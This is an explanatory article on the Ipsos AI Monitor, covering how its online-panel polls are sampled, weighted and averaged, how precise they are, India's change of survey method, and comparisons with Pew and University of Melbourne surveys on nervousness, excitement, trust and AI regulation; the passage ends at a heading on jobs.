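# The Ipsos AI Monitor and how to read its polling on public attitudes toward AI

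## What the Ipsos AI Monitor is and how each edition is made

The Ipsos AI Monitor is a yearly survey of what people think and feel about artificial intelligence. Ipsos, a French market research company, asks roughly 23,000 people in some 30 countries whether AI makes them nervous or excited, whether they trust the companies that use it, and what they expect it to do to their work and daily life. It runs the Monitor on Global Advisor, its online platform for multi-country surveys. Ipsos was founded in 1975, and its shares trade in Paris. At the time of the first edition, it had more than 18,000 employees in 90 markets and called itself the third-largest company in its business.

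People who quote the Monitor usually quote one percentage, for a country or for the world. How informative that percentage is depends on who answered, how Ipsos weighted and averaged the answers, and whether it used the same methods the year before, which it did not in India.

### The five editions

Ipsos conducted the first round of interviews, or wave, for the World Economic Forum between November 19 and December 3, 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both organizations published the results in January 2022, Ipsos in a set of charts titled *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and the Forum in a release titled *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022).

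Neither title contains the words "AI Monitor", and nor does that of the next report, *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023), which Ipsos announced under the headline *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023). The name is on the cover of the June 2024 report, in which Ipsos (2024) also called the 2023 report the "second instalment" of the series. Ipsos therefore applied the name retroactively, with the Forum's survey as the first edition. Counting from that survey, Ipsos calls the latest edition the "fifth annual" on its page *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026).

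By 2024 Ipsos was running the Monitor without external sponsors or partners, according to its Indian release, *Indians perceive artificial intelligence more a boon than bane* (2024). The 21-country AI survey that Ipsos (2026) conducts for Google is a separate series.

| Edition | Interviews | Countries | People | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Nov 19 – Dec 3, 2021 | 28 | 19,504 | First wave; effects of AI on 13 areas of life |
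| July 2023 | May 26 – June 9, 2023 | 31 | 22,816 | Excitement; trust in AI not to discriminate; trust in companies to protect personal data |
| June 2024 | April 19 – May 3, 2024 | 32 | 23,685 | The name; trust in other people not to discriminate |
| June 2025 | March 21 – April 4, 2025 | 30 | 23,216 | Government regulation; disclosure of AI use; human-made or AI-made content |
| June 2026 | March 20 – April 3, 2026 | 32 | 23,532 | Environmental costs; time saved at work |

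An edition's cover year sometimes differs from the year of its interviews. Ipsos conducted the 2022 edition's interviews in late 2021, so the jump in nervousness between the 2022 and 2023 editions spans 18 months, while later waves are 11 or 12 months apart.

Ipsos also published two sample sizes for the first wave. Its press release, *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development* (2022), gives 19,504 people in the opening summary and 19,054 in the method note. The note lists 11 country samples of about 1,000 people and 17 of about 500, which add up to about 19,500, so the second number is a mistake.

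### From a panel to a percentage

Respondents on an online platform of this kind are volunteers who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards, and were not drawn at random from a register of residents. People without internet access cannot take part. Ipsos advertises one such panel, iSay, at the top of its website, but does not identify the source of each country's respondents in its method notes for the Monitor. For *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, instead combined telephone, face-to-face and online interviews and based the results on national samples.

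Ipsos then limits the sample by age, in most countries to people from 16 to 74. The lower limit is 18 in Canada, Ireland, Israel, Malaysia, South Africa, Türkiye and the United States, 20 in Thailand, and 21 in Indonesia and Singapore. In India the sample includes everyone aged 18 and over. Leaving out people over 74 probably makes the results slightly more favorable to AI, because enthusiasm falls with age. In 2023 Ipsos found that AI products excited 64% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, and 38% of baby boomers, the oldest group in the survey.

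Ipsos aims for about 1,000 interviews in some countries and about 500 in others. In 2026, fifteen countries had the larger sample, including the United States, Britain, China, India and Japan. The other seventeen, including Indonesia, South Korea, Poland and South Africa, had the smaller one. The sample sizes for some countries change from year to year. Ipsos (2025) doubled Belgium's sample to 1,000 and conducted 2,000 interviews in Japan. In 2026, Japan's sample returned to 1,000 and the Netherlands' rose from 500 to 1,000.

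A panel rarely has the same mix of people as the country, so Ipsos weights the answers, counting some more than others so that the sample resembles the population in the latest census. Suppose women make up 45% of the interviews and 51% of the adults. Each woman's answer then counts 51/45, or 1.13 times, and each man's counts 49/55, or 0.89 times. Weighting corrects the sample for the traits in the weighting scheme, but not for traits the census does not record, such as a liking for new technology. People who enjoy online surveys may well like new technology more than their neighbors do.

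Most of the headline figures come from statements that respondents agree or disagree with, such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". Ipsos combines those who agree strongly and those who agree somewhat into a single agree share, which counts both equally. Excitement and nervousness are separate statements, so one person can agree with both, and the two shares need not add up to 100%. In 2025, an average of 52% agreed that AI made them excited and 53% that it made them nervous. On the nervousness statement, 39% disagreed and the remaining 8% gave neither answer.

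In the first wave, Ipsos opened with a definition of AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence". Its charts for 2023 and 2025 show the question without the definition, and it is unclear whether respondents still saw one. A change in the answer options does affect comparisons between waves. In 2021 Ipsos asked whether AI would make various parts of life better or worse, and 77% expected better entertainment. Later waves added a third answer, "stay the same". In 2025, 49% expected better entertainment options, 29% expected them to stay the same, and 14% expected them to get worse. Much of the drop from 77% to 49% may therefore come from the added answer rather than from declining optimism.

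Finally, Ipsos calculates the country average as the plain mean of the national results, so Ireland counts as much as India, which has more than 250 times its population. Ipsos cautions that this average isn't adjusted for population size and isn't a worldwide total. The 53% therefore doesn't mean that half the world is nervous about AI.

The mean also moves when the list of countries changes. Russia and Saudi Arabia took part only in the first wave. China is in the 2022, 2024 and 2026 editions but not the other two. In 2024, according to Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks. If a country with that score had joined the 30 in the 2025 edition, whose mean was 56%, the mean would have risen to about 57% without anyone changing their mind. For 2023, Ipsos calculated that nervousness rose 13 points between the two published averages and 12 points in the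 24 countries it treated as comparable.

### Whom a national sample stands for

In 2025 Ipsos considered only 17 of its country samples representative of the general adult population under 75: Sweden, Poland, Hungary, Germany, Switzerland, Italy, Spain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Great Britain, the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The respondents are volunteers rather than a random sample, so "representative" here means that they resemble the population on the characteristics used for weighting.

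Elsewhere, Ipsos says, its respondents are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the general population, and the results reflect the views of the "connected" part of it. Weighting to the census evidently does not remove this difference, since Ipsos describes both in the same method note. In 2025 Ipsos applied the "connected" label to Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye, and also to Ireland, which is not an emerging economy. It described India's sample separately, as urban. In 2026 the connected samples include China, India, Indonesia and Thailand.

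This matters because many of the most enthusiastic countries are on the connected list. Ipsos's 2023 breakdown gives a rough idea of how much the sample contributes to that enthusiasm. Across the countries, AI products excited 59% of more educated respondents and 47% of less educated ones, and 61% of people with high incomes and 50% of those with low incomes. A sample with too many well-off graduates will therefore overstate enthusiasm.

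But Thailand (80%) and Sweden (32%) were 48 points apart that year, and a sample tilted toward educated or high-income people cannot produce a gap that large when the education and income groups differ by 11 or 12 points. South Korea, whose sample Ipsos does call representative, came second with 76%. This check is limited because even the less educated respondents are people who answer online surveys, and a Thai farmer who never uses the internet could think differently from all of them.

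### How precise the figures are

Ipsos reports a credibility interval of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for online polls of 1,000 people and plus or minus 5 points for polls of 500. This interval looks like the margin of error in an election poll but is based on different reasoning.

A margin of error belongs to a random sample. If every adult has a known chance of selection, probability theory gives the distance by which a sample is likely to miss. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share near 50%, about 95 samples in 100 will land within

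1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

of the true value. That is 3.1 points for 1,000 people and 4.4 points for 500. With volunteers nobody knows the chances of selection, so the formula does not strictly apply.

A credibility interval comes from Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with an assumption about where the true share might lie, updates it with the survey answers, and reports a range that very probably contains the true share. The range's accuracy depends on the analyst's assumptions, above all that the volunteers, once weighted, answer as everyone else would have. Ipsos's intervals are about an eighth wider than the margins of error for random samples, which gives a little leeway, but they still measure only the error from interviewing a few hundred people instead of millions. If panel members like AI more than other people do, interviewing 5,000 of them would narrow the interval without reducing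 that bias.

To compare two waves, a reader has to allow for noise in both. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

- 500 people in each wave: √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points
- 1,000 people in each wave: √(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 5 points
- 500 in one and 1,000 in the other, as in the Netherlands in 2025 and 2026: √(5² + 3.5²) ≈ 6 points

A change smaller than this may be noise. In South Korea, which has about 500 respondents a year, excitement was 76% in 2023, 73% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. Neither yearly drop is large enough to distinguish from noise, so neither supports a headline. The total drop is 7 points, right at the threshold, but the intervals are somewhat narrower for shares far from 50%, so the decline was probably real.

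A difference that passes the threshold can still be due to luck. If the interval is a 95% one, as is usual, about one comparison in twenty will pass by luck, or one or two countries per question in a survey of 30. The country average is much steadier, because the errors of 30 samples partly cancel out. Ipsos states no interval for it, but the same arithmetic gives less than 1 point either way. Adding or dropping a country like China can move the average as much as sampling noise does.

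### The change of method in India

All of this assumes that Ipsos collects the answers in the same way each time. In India it has changed its method twice.

Ipsos interviewed about 500 Indians online for the first wave. From 2023 to 2025 it used IndiaBus, its monthly survey of urban households in socio-economic classes A, B and C, the upper and middle grades of a scale that Indian market researchers use. About 1,800 of the roughly 2,200 respondents answered face to face and 400 online. In 2026 all of the roughly 1,000 Indian respondents answered online.

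| Edition | Indian sample | Excited | More benefits than drawbacks | Will profoundly change my daily life | Nervous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 500 online | not asked | 71% | 74% | 53% |
| 2023 | 1,800 face to face, 400 online | 66% | 65% | 65% | 58% |
| 2024 | 1,800 face to face, 400 online | 63% | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| 2025 | 1,800 face to face, 400 online | 65% | 67% | 67% | 65% |
| 2026 | 1,000 online | 79% | 80% | 84% | 63% |

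Between 2025 and 2026, excitement in India rose by 14 points, belief in AI's benefits by 13, and the expectation that AI will change daily life by 17. Nervousness barely moved. With samples this large, anything above 4 or 5 points is more than noise, so the three rises are real differences between the two groups of respondents, but they may not mean that Indians changed their minds. Ipsos prints no earlier Indian figures in the 2026 report. It was just as careful after the first switch, when it compared 24 countries with 2021 and left India out.

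There are good reasons to suspect the sample. In *71% Indians Say AI's Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026), a release from Ipsos's Indian branch, its chief executive, Suresh Ramalingam, described the results as more urban and as the views of a higher socio-economic class. The 2023 breakdown by education and income suggests how such a group would answer. Better-educated and richer people were more excited than others, saw more benefits and expected more change, but were about equally nervous, and the Indian figures moved in the same pattern.

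India's results also shifted at the first switch, but in the opposite direction. When Ipsos went from online to mostly face-to-face interviews, the share of Indians who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell by 6 points, and the share who expected their daily life to change fell by 9. In the 24 comparable countries, the same two measures rose by 3 and 7 points. India's rise in 2026 was also not part of a worldwide surge, since the country average for expecting daily life to change went from 67% in 2025 to 66% in 2026.

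A gap of about 17 points between online and face-to-face respondents would account for the entire rise in excitement among Indians, from 65% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, even if opinion in both groups stayed the same. If 79% of the 400 Indians who answered online in 2025 were already excited, about 62% of the 1,800 who answered face to face would have had to be excited to produce the combined figure of 65%.

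Nobody outside Ipsos knows whether that gap existed. It would have to be wider than the 12 points between more and less educated respondents in 2023, but people who answer online may also differ in other ways from people who answer at the door, and some people answer an interviewer differently than they would answer online. Indian opinion, or at least the Monitor's measure of it, can also change quickly. Nervousness rose 14 points, from 51% in 2024 to 65% in 2025, with no change in method. (*Trust and transparency emerge key cornerstones of AI usage among Indians* (2025), Ipsos India's release for that year, puts the 2025 figure at 66%.) A true rise of several points in excitement within a year is therefore quite possible, and the 2026 figures may well reflect both the new sample and a real change in opinion.

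Ipsos could partly answer this question by publishing the answers of its 400 online respondents from 2025 separately. Until it does, it is fairer to compare 2026 with the first wave, which was also online. Over those four years and a few months, belief in AI's benefits rose by 9 points, while nervousness and the expectation that AI will change daily life each rose by 10. All three increases are above the 6-point threshold for samples of 500 and 1,000. Among Indians who take online surveys, hope and worry about AI seem to have grown by about the same amount.

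## Nervousness and excitement, by country and over time

Ipsos asks respondents whether they agree that products and services using artificial intelligence "make me nervous" and, separately, that they "make me excited". In 2026, an average of 50% of respondents across 32 countries agreed with the first statement and 51% with the second.

Ipsos notes that in many cases the same people feel both emotions, and in some countries the shares are large enough to prove it. In Thailand, 77% were excited and 61% were nervous. Those shares add up to 138%, so at least 38% must have agreed with both statements. In Japan the shares were 47% and 31%, so at least 22% agreed with neither. The two averages add up to 101%, so almost any amount of overlap is possible.

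| Country, 2026 | Excited | Nervous | Excited minus nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 40% | +43 |
| India | 79% | 63% | +16 |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% | +16 |
| Indonesia | 76% | 43% | +33 |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | +16 |
| United States | 33% | 64% | −31 |
| Britain | 29% | 62% | −33 |
| Canada | 26% | 67% | −41 |
| Country average | 51% | 50% | +1 |

The popular summary that the Anglosphere (Ipsos's label for the main English-speaking countries) is wary and emerging Asia is optimistic is about right for excitement, but not for nervousness. *The British reserve*, from Ipsos, is about the 62% of Britons who are nervous, and Indians and Thais are as nervous as they are. In Singapore, which is one of the world's richest countries rather than an emerging one, 58% were nervous in 2025, 5 points above that year's average. Ipsos's regional averages don't help much here, because its Asia-Pacific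 average includes Australia and New Zealand.

In Ipsos's 2025 results, the English-speaking countries stood out for their nervousness about AI, which ranged from 61% in Britain to 67% in Australia, compared with 50% to 55% in Belgium, Sweden and the Netherlands. But excitement was similarly low in both groups, at 31% in Canada and 38% in the United States, compared with 32% in Belgium, 34% in Sweden and 39% in the Netherlands.

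### What other surveys find

The Pew Research Center's spring 2025 survey is a good check on these results because it reached people who never join an online panel. Pew interviewed people face to face in ten countries, including Indonesia, India and Brazil, and by telephone in thirteen others. In the United States and Australia, it used panels with randomly recruited members. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, and 5,023 Americans answered the question about feelings.

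Ipsos asks two questions, but Pew asked only one, which was whether the increased use of AI in daily life made respondents feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the median for each answer, meaning the middle value when the results from all 25 countries are put in order. The medians were 34% for "more concerned", 42% for "equally" and 16% for "more excited". Even in Israel, the most enthusiastic country, only 29% were more excited than concerned.

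Pew's results look far gloomier than the Monitor's, but much of the difference comes from Pew's middle answer. Someone who agrees with both of Ipsos's statements can choose "equally" in Pew's survey and is then not counted as excited. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) notes that in American polls, too, many people choose a middle answer when one is available, and fewer report a positive view. Comparing how countries rank in the two surveys is therefore safer than comparing their percentages.

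| Country, 2025 | Ipsos: excited | Ipsos: nervous | Pew: more excited | Pew: equally | Pew: more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 80% | 43% | 14% | 49% | 32% |
| South Korea | 69% | 40% | 22% | 61% | 16% |
| India | 65% | 65% | 16% | 39% | 19% |
| Brazil | 57% | 46% | 10% | 37% | 48% |
| Japan | 46% | 29% | 16% | 55% | 28% |
| United States | 38% | 64% | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| Britain | 37% | 61% | 13% | 46% | 39% |
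| Sweden | 34% | 55% | 22% | 45% | 31% |
| Canada | 31% | 64% | 9% | 45% | 45% |

Pew also found that the English-speaking countries were wary of AI. In the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, concern was above Pew's median and excitement was below it. Roser compared five recent US surveys that used random samples and differently worded questions, and in each one more Americans were negative about AI than positive.

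Pew's results give much less support to Ipsos's finding that people in emerging countries are enthusiastic. Indonesia was the most excited country in the Monitor in 2025, 46 points ahead of Sweden. In Pew's survey, a larger share of Swedes than Indonesians were mainly excited, and the shares who were concerned differed by no more than a point. Brazilians were 19 points more excited than Americans in the Ipsos poll, but their answers to Pew were almost identical to those of Americans.

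The middle answer can't account for all of this. In Indonesia, 80% of Ipsos's respondents agreed that AI excited them and 43% agreed that it made them nervous, so at least 37% agreed with the first statement but not the second. Most of them would presumably call themselves more excited than concerned, but only 14% of Indonesians told Pew they were. The same subtraction for South Korea gives at least 29%, not far from Pew's 22%. Ipsos calls its South Korean sample representative, but its Indonesian sample reflects only the "connected" public.

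*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a third survey, which is closer to Ipsos's. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries and ran online between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, and the consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the study. They randomly assigned each respondent to answer about AI in general, generative AI, AI in health care or AI in hiring and promotion. Respondents rated how optimistic, worried and excited they felt on a five-point scale, and the published shares count everyone who felt an emotion at least moderately.

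In the 17 emerging economies, 74% of people felt excited and 56% worried, compared with 51% and 64% in the advanced economies. The results for China, with more than 80% excited and 43% worried, are nearly the same as Ipsos's for 2026. The two surveys differ much more on some other countries. Gillespie and colleagues found 75% of Brazilians and 70% of Japanese worried, while in Ipsos's 2025 wave only 46% and 29% were nervous. Brazilians thus appear worried in two of the three surveys, with the Monitor as the exception.

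The Melbourne study can't settle whether people in emerging countries really are so enthusiastic, though, because it also used online panels and may share their bias. Of the three, only Pew interviewed people in their homes in Indonesia and Brazil.

### Why countries differ

In 2025 Ipsos suggested that hopes for the national economy were perhaps the most compelling explanation for the differences between countries. The countries most excited about AI also tended to be those where people expected it to improve the economy. This explanation is plausible, but both answers come from the same respondents and both are opinions about AI. Someone with a generally good opinion of AI will be excited about it and expect it to help the economy, even if neither view causes the other. A stronger test would compare excitement about AI with economic optimism measured in a survey that didn't mention AI.

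National wealth alone is a poor guide to which countries are excited about AI. The Melbourne team, following the International Monetary Fund, counts Argentina, Hungary and Poland as emerging economies, and excitement in all three was below Ipsos's average in 2025. South Korea and Singapore are rich, and people there are excited about AI. The benefits people have had from AI so far may matter more. Among respondents to the Melbourne survey who had experience with the kind of AI they were asked about, 82% in emerging economies reported seeing benefits from it, compared with 65% in advanced economies. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI is more valuable where it fills a gap, such as a shortage of doctors.

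Ipsos checked the median age of each country and found that age was not the main explanation for the differences between countries, even though young people like AI more and many emerging countries are young. Pew's polling shows that age can matter a great deal within a country. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. But 47% of Americans under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with only 38% of Japanese aged 50 and over, and the age of the two populations cannot explain that gap.

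In 2026, Ipsos suggested that people may be warier of AI in countries that are defending their position in the world and more hopeful in countries that are trying to change it. Canada and China fit this pattern. Argentina is harder to explain, because only 43% of Argentines were excited in 2025, even though decades of economic crises have given them good reason to want change. The larger problem is that almost any result can be made to fit unless someone decides beforehand which countries are defending their position and which are trying to improve it. Ipsos has also suggested that distrust of government regulation adds to nervousness, especially in the United States.

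The remaining two explanations concern the survey itself.

The first is that Ipsos surveys people online. Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited. In Greece, 20% of them were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often. An online sample leaves out the people who use the internet least, who are few in a country like Sweden but many in Indonesia. Pew's figures on awareness suggest how much these Indonesians differ from Ipsos's respondents. Only 18% of Indonesians told Pew that they had heard or read a lot about AI, while 91% in the Monitor said they had a good understanding of what it is, the highest share of any country.

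Gillespie and colleagues had the same problem. Their samples in emerging economies contained too many graduates, and 87% of their Indian respondents had a university degree. When they controlled for age and education, in effect comparing people of similar age and schooling across countries, the differences remained. This is good evidence that educated Indians feel differently about AI than educated Americans, but weaker evidence about Indians in general, since every respondent answered online.

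The second is acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever it says. Survey researchers have long known that this tendency varies between countries. It is a particular risk for the Monitor, which measures both nervousness and excitement by asking people whether they agree with a statement.

Acquiescence should raise excitement and nervousness together, so subtracting nervousness from excitement removes much of its effect. By this measure Thailand, India and Japan are level at +16, even though Thais and Indians agreed with both statements about 30 points more often than the Japanese did. Other results also point to a Japanese reluctance to agree. Japan had the lowest share in the Monitor claiming a good understanding of AI (41%), but the highest share in Pew's survey who had heard a lot about it (53%). Hearing about AI is not the same as understanding it, but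 an unusually connected sample can't explain the contrast, because Ipsos considers its Japanese sample representative. And when the Melbourne team asked the Japanese how worried they were, instead of asking them to agree that they were nervous, a large majority said they were worried.

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements, cannot explain the gap between China and Canada, because the Chinese were more excited and also less nervous. People in enthusiastic countries also aren't much more likely to agree with every statement. In 2025 an average of 79% wanted companies to disclose their use of AI, compared with 83% in Thailand and 80% in both Malaysia and Mexico. Indonesia had the highest share, at 91%, but its nervousness was 10 points below average, which is hard to explain by acquiescence.

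Careless respondents can have a similar effect within any country. Roser excludes all polls based on panels that anyone can join, and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew found 3% with a random panel. If people who agree with everything accounted for the whole difference, they would make up about 18% of that age group in the first poll, and they would raise a true share of 50% to 59%. The Monitor may have far fewer of them, but a nine-point error would be far outside Ipsos's credibility interval.

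The evidence supports a real difference between the English-speaking countries and much of Asia. Among the Asian countries, the evidence is strongest for China and South Korea. The size of the difference is much less certain, and the Monitor probably overstates enthusiasm in Indonesia and Brazil by a wide margin.

### How feelings have changed

Average nervousness rose from 39% in the 2022 edition to 52% in 2023 and has moved little since. It was 53% in 2025 and 50% in 2026. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, gives the 2025 figure as 52%.

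ChatGPT came out between the Monitor's first two waves, so they cannot show whether people became nervous before or after its release. The Melbourne study surveyed 17 of its countries just before the release, when 49% felt worried, and again two years later, when 62% did. If both studies are right, much of the increase came after ChatGPT's release, and the lack of change in the Monitor since mid-2023 suggests that it came quickly.

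Gillespie and colleagues found that excitement in South Korea rose from 57% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, the only increase among the 17 countries, while Ipsos recorded a 7-point decline there between 2023 and 2025. Both findings can be true if Koreans became more excited in the months after ChatGPT appeared and then somewhat less excited.

The latest drop in nervousness, from 53% to 50%, is hard to interpret. Nervousness fell by no more than 2 points in Canada, the United States, Britain, India, Thailand, Indonesia and Japan, and rose in several of them. The decline must therefore come from other countries or from those new to the survey. Adding China, which was absent in 2025, lowers the average by less than half a point.

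The published average for excitement fell by 1 point, from 52% to 51%, but it fell by about 2 points on average in the 28 countries that Ipsos compares between the two years. The published decline is smaller because the list of countries and the samples changed. China's return to the survey, at 83%, raised the average by about 1 point, and India's 14-point rise after its change of method added nearly half a point.

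Excitement declined slightly between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, at least among people who answer these surveys. The average across 28 countries fell by 2 points, and a change of only a little over 1 point is enough to indicate a real shift in that average. In a single country, a 2-point fall would be too small to indicate a real change.

The decline was uneven. In Britain excitement fell from 37% to 29%, and in Germany from 45% to 37%. Both 8-point drops exceed the threshold for either sample size. If Ipsos's intervals are 95% ones, a change this large in a sample of 1,000 would happen by chance less than once in 500 comparisons. In South Africa excitement rose from 61% to 68%. With about 500 respondents a year, that 7-point rise is right at the threshold, and chance alone should produce about one change of that size among 28 countries, so it is weak evidence of growing optimism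 there.

Americans and Canadians each became 5 points less excited, which is also a borderline change for one country. But excitement fell in Britain the same year, and a drop in all three English-speaking countries is less likely to be chance. Nervousness was level in the United States and rose by 1 point in Britain and 3 in Canada, all well within the noise. People in these countries seem to have become less excited about AI without becoming more nervous about it.

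## Trust, regulation, jobs and daily life

How excited people in a country are about AI is a poor guide to how much they trust the companies that use it. In 2025 Ipsos found that 69% of South Koreans were excited by AI products, but only 39% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. In Hungary, fewer people were excited (44%), but more trusted companies to protect their data (55%).

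### Companies and the technology itself

In 2026 an average of 47% of respondents trusted companies that use AI to protect their data, 1 point less than in 2025. Trust fell from 72% to 58% in Indonesia and from 64% to 52% in Singapore. Both drops are well above the 7-point threshold for samples of 500, so they are very unlikely to be noise. But they may have little to do with AI. A large data leak could reduce trust in all companies, and Ipsos's 2025 report has no matching statement about companies in general to compare with. In Britain, trust rose from 33% to 37%, a change too small to mean much.

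Surveys of random samples also find Americans distrustful. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew report on 5,119 adults, found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That is close to the 58% of Americans who told Ipsos in 2025 that they did not trust companies using AI with their data. In the Pew survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to be more secure.

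Support for disclosure is much broader. In 2026, 80% agreed that products and services using AI should have to disclose it. Even in Japan, where people agree with few of Ipsos's statements, 66% agreed in 2025. But the statement is easy to agree with because it mentions no drawbacks and leaves open what a company would have to disclose, and where.

A company that discloses its use of AI would not necessarily lose people's trust. In 2025, 30% of respondents said they would trust a brand more if it used AI to create images or video for its advertising, 31% said they would trust it less, and 38% saw no difference. For AI-written product reviews, 29% would trust the brand more and 35% would trust it less. Answers varied widely by country. For reviews, 69% of Indonesians would trust the brand more, while 53% of Canadians would trust it less.

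The Monitor's most surprising result on trust is that more respondents trusted AI not to discriminate against any group of people (55% in 2026) than trusted people not to (47%). The gap was about the same in 2025 but varied widely by country. It was 25 points in Poland, 23 in Argentina and 19 in South Korea, compared with 4 in the United States and 1 in Britain. In Singapore, slightly more respondents trusted people (71%) than AI (70%).

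These answers reflect reputation and can't show that AI discriminates less than people do, because few respondents can check how an AI system treats different groups. Most people have met someone prejudiced, but an applicant rejected by a biased hiring program sees no obvious sign of the bias. The statement about people is also very hard to agree with, since knowing one bigoted neighbor is reason enough to disagree.

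The result doesn't show that people would rather have AI make decisions about them, either. Fairness matters a great deal in screening job applicants, yet Ipsos found in 2025 that this was among the uses of AI that made people most uncomfortable.

### Governments

In 2025, an average of 54% of respondents trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The published 2026 report doesn't include this question, so the 2025 figures are still the Monitor's latest. Ipsos announced that more people trust governments than companies, because only 48% trusted companies with their data. But the two percentages measure trust in different tasks, regulating AI and protecting customer data, so they don't show that people trust governments more overall.

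In a similar question that spring, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their country to regulate AI "effectively" (*Topline questionnaire*, 2025).

| Country, 2025 | Ipsos: trust the government | Ipsos: nervous about AI | Pew: trust the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | 58% | not surveyed |
| Indonesia | 76% | 43% | 74% |
| India | 65% | 65% | 89% |
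| Argentina | 61% | 46% | 33% |
| Germany | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Australia | 46% | 67% | 65% |
| Canada | 40% | 64% | 64% |
| Britain | 39% | 61% | 57% |
| Japan | 32% | 29% | 41% |
| United States | 31% | 64% | 44% |

Ipsos's idea that distrust of government adds to nervousness fits the figures for the United States, but not those for Japan or Singapore. The Japanese trusted their government about as little as Americans did and were the least nervous in the survey. Singaporeans trusted theirs the most and were more nervous than average.

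Across all 30 countries, the correlation between trust in government and nervousness about AI is about 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. It is still only about −0.15 without Japan, the country that least fits a link between distrust and nervousness. Trust and excitement have a correlation of about 0.7. Countries with little trust in their government tend to be unexcited about AI rather than nervous about it.

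Acquiescence complicates this test, because a habit of agreeing strengthens the link between trust and excitement and could hide a negative one between trust and nervousness. Pew's questions don't have this problem, because respondents choose between answers instead of agreeing or disagreeing. In Pew's results, countries with less trust have more people who are mainly concerned about AI, with a correlation of about −0.5. But "more concerned than excited" can describe someone who is very worried or someone who is only a little worried and not excited at all. Subtracting nervousness from excitement in Ipsos's results gives a comparable measure, and its correlation with trust is about 0.55. In both surveys, then, trust goes with more excitement relative to worry, and the Monitor's results suggest that excitement is the part that varies with trust.

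The same link exists among individuals. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece the difference was 35 points. These results don't show whether trust makes people enthusiastic or the reverse.

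In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were also more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. The United States had a Democratic president in August 2024 and a Republican one in February 2026. Gottfried and colleagues found that over that period, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Many Americans seem to be giving their opinion of the administration as much as of AI policy.

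#### Why Pew and Ipsos differ

Americans appear much more trusting of their country's ability to regulate AI in Pew's polling than in Ipsos's. In March 2025, Pew found that 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. The corresponding shares in the Monitor, conducted in March and April, were 31% and 58%.

The word "effectively" is probably not the main reason for the gap between Ipsos's 31% and Pew's 44%. Pew used the word again in two other surveys of its American panel, but asked about confidence in "the U.S. government" rather than trust in the United States. In August 2024, 29% had at least some confidence, and in February 2026, 25% did, both closer to Ipsos's result than to Pew's 44%. Naming the government probably lowers the result, since people who dislike the current administration may still trust the courts, the states or the country as a whole. The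 answer options also changed, from four levels of trust to five levels of confidence. Anyone who put Pew's three results in order would see trust rise by 15 points and then fall by 19, but much of that movement would come from differences between the questions.

Wording can't explain the differences elsewhere. If people trust their country more than their government, Pew's figures should be higher everywhere. They are 24 points higher in Canada and 21 in Germany, but 28 points lower in Argentina, 17 in Mexico and 12 in Brazil. Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 23% of Argentines chose, but excluding them would raise trust in Argentina only to about 43%, still well below Ipsos's 61%. Pew interviewed people face to face in all three Latin American countries, and Ipsos's online respondents may be more trusting. India doesn't fit this explanation, because Pew also interviewed people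 face to face there and found far more trust than Ipsos did.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes Southeast Asians as the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI. The Monitor's four highest results do come from Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. Of these four countries, Pew covered only Indonesia, where its result is close to the Monitor's.

#### Trust in a regulator is not support for regulation

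None of these questions measures whether people want more regulation. Someone who distrusts the government may want strict laws but doubt that politicians will pass them, or may want the government to leave AI alone. Someone who trusts the government may think the existing rules are good enough.

Surveys that ask directly about regulation get different results. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, from the study by Gillespie and colleagues, reports majority support in almost all 47 countries for every form of regulation in the survey, and that 87% of respondents want laws against AI-generated misinformation. Americans have little confidence in their government to regulate AI, but 63% told Pew in 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly.

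People may also prefer a regulator other than their own country. Only 22% of Greeks trusted Greece to regulate AI effectively, but 38% trusted the European Union. Even Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as the United States (44%). The 31% in the Monitor is therefore not evidence that Americans oppose regulating AI.

### Jobs

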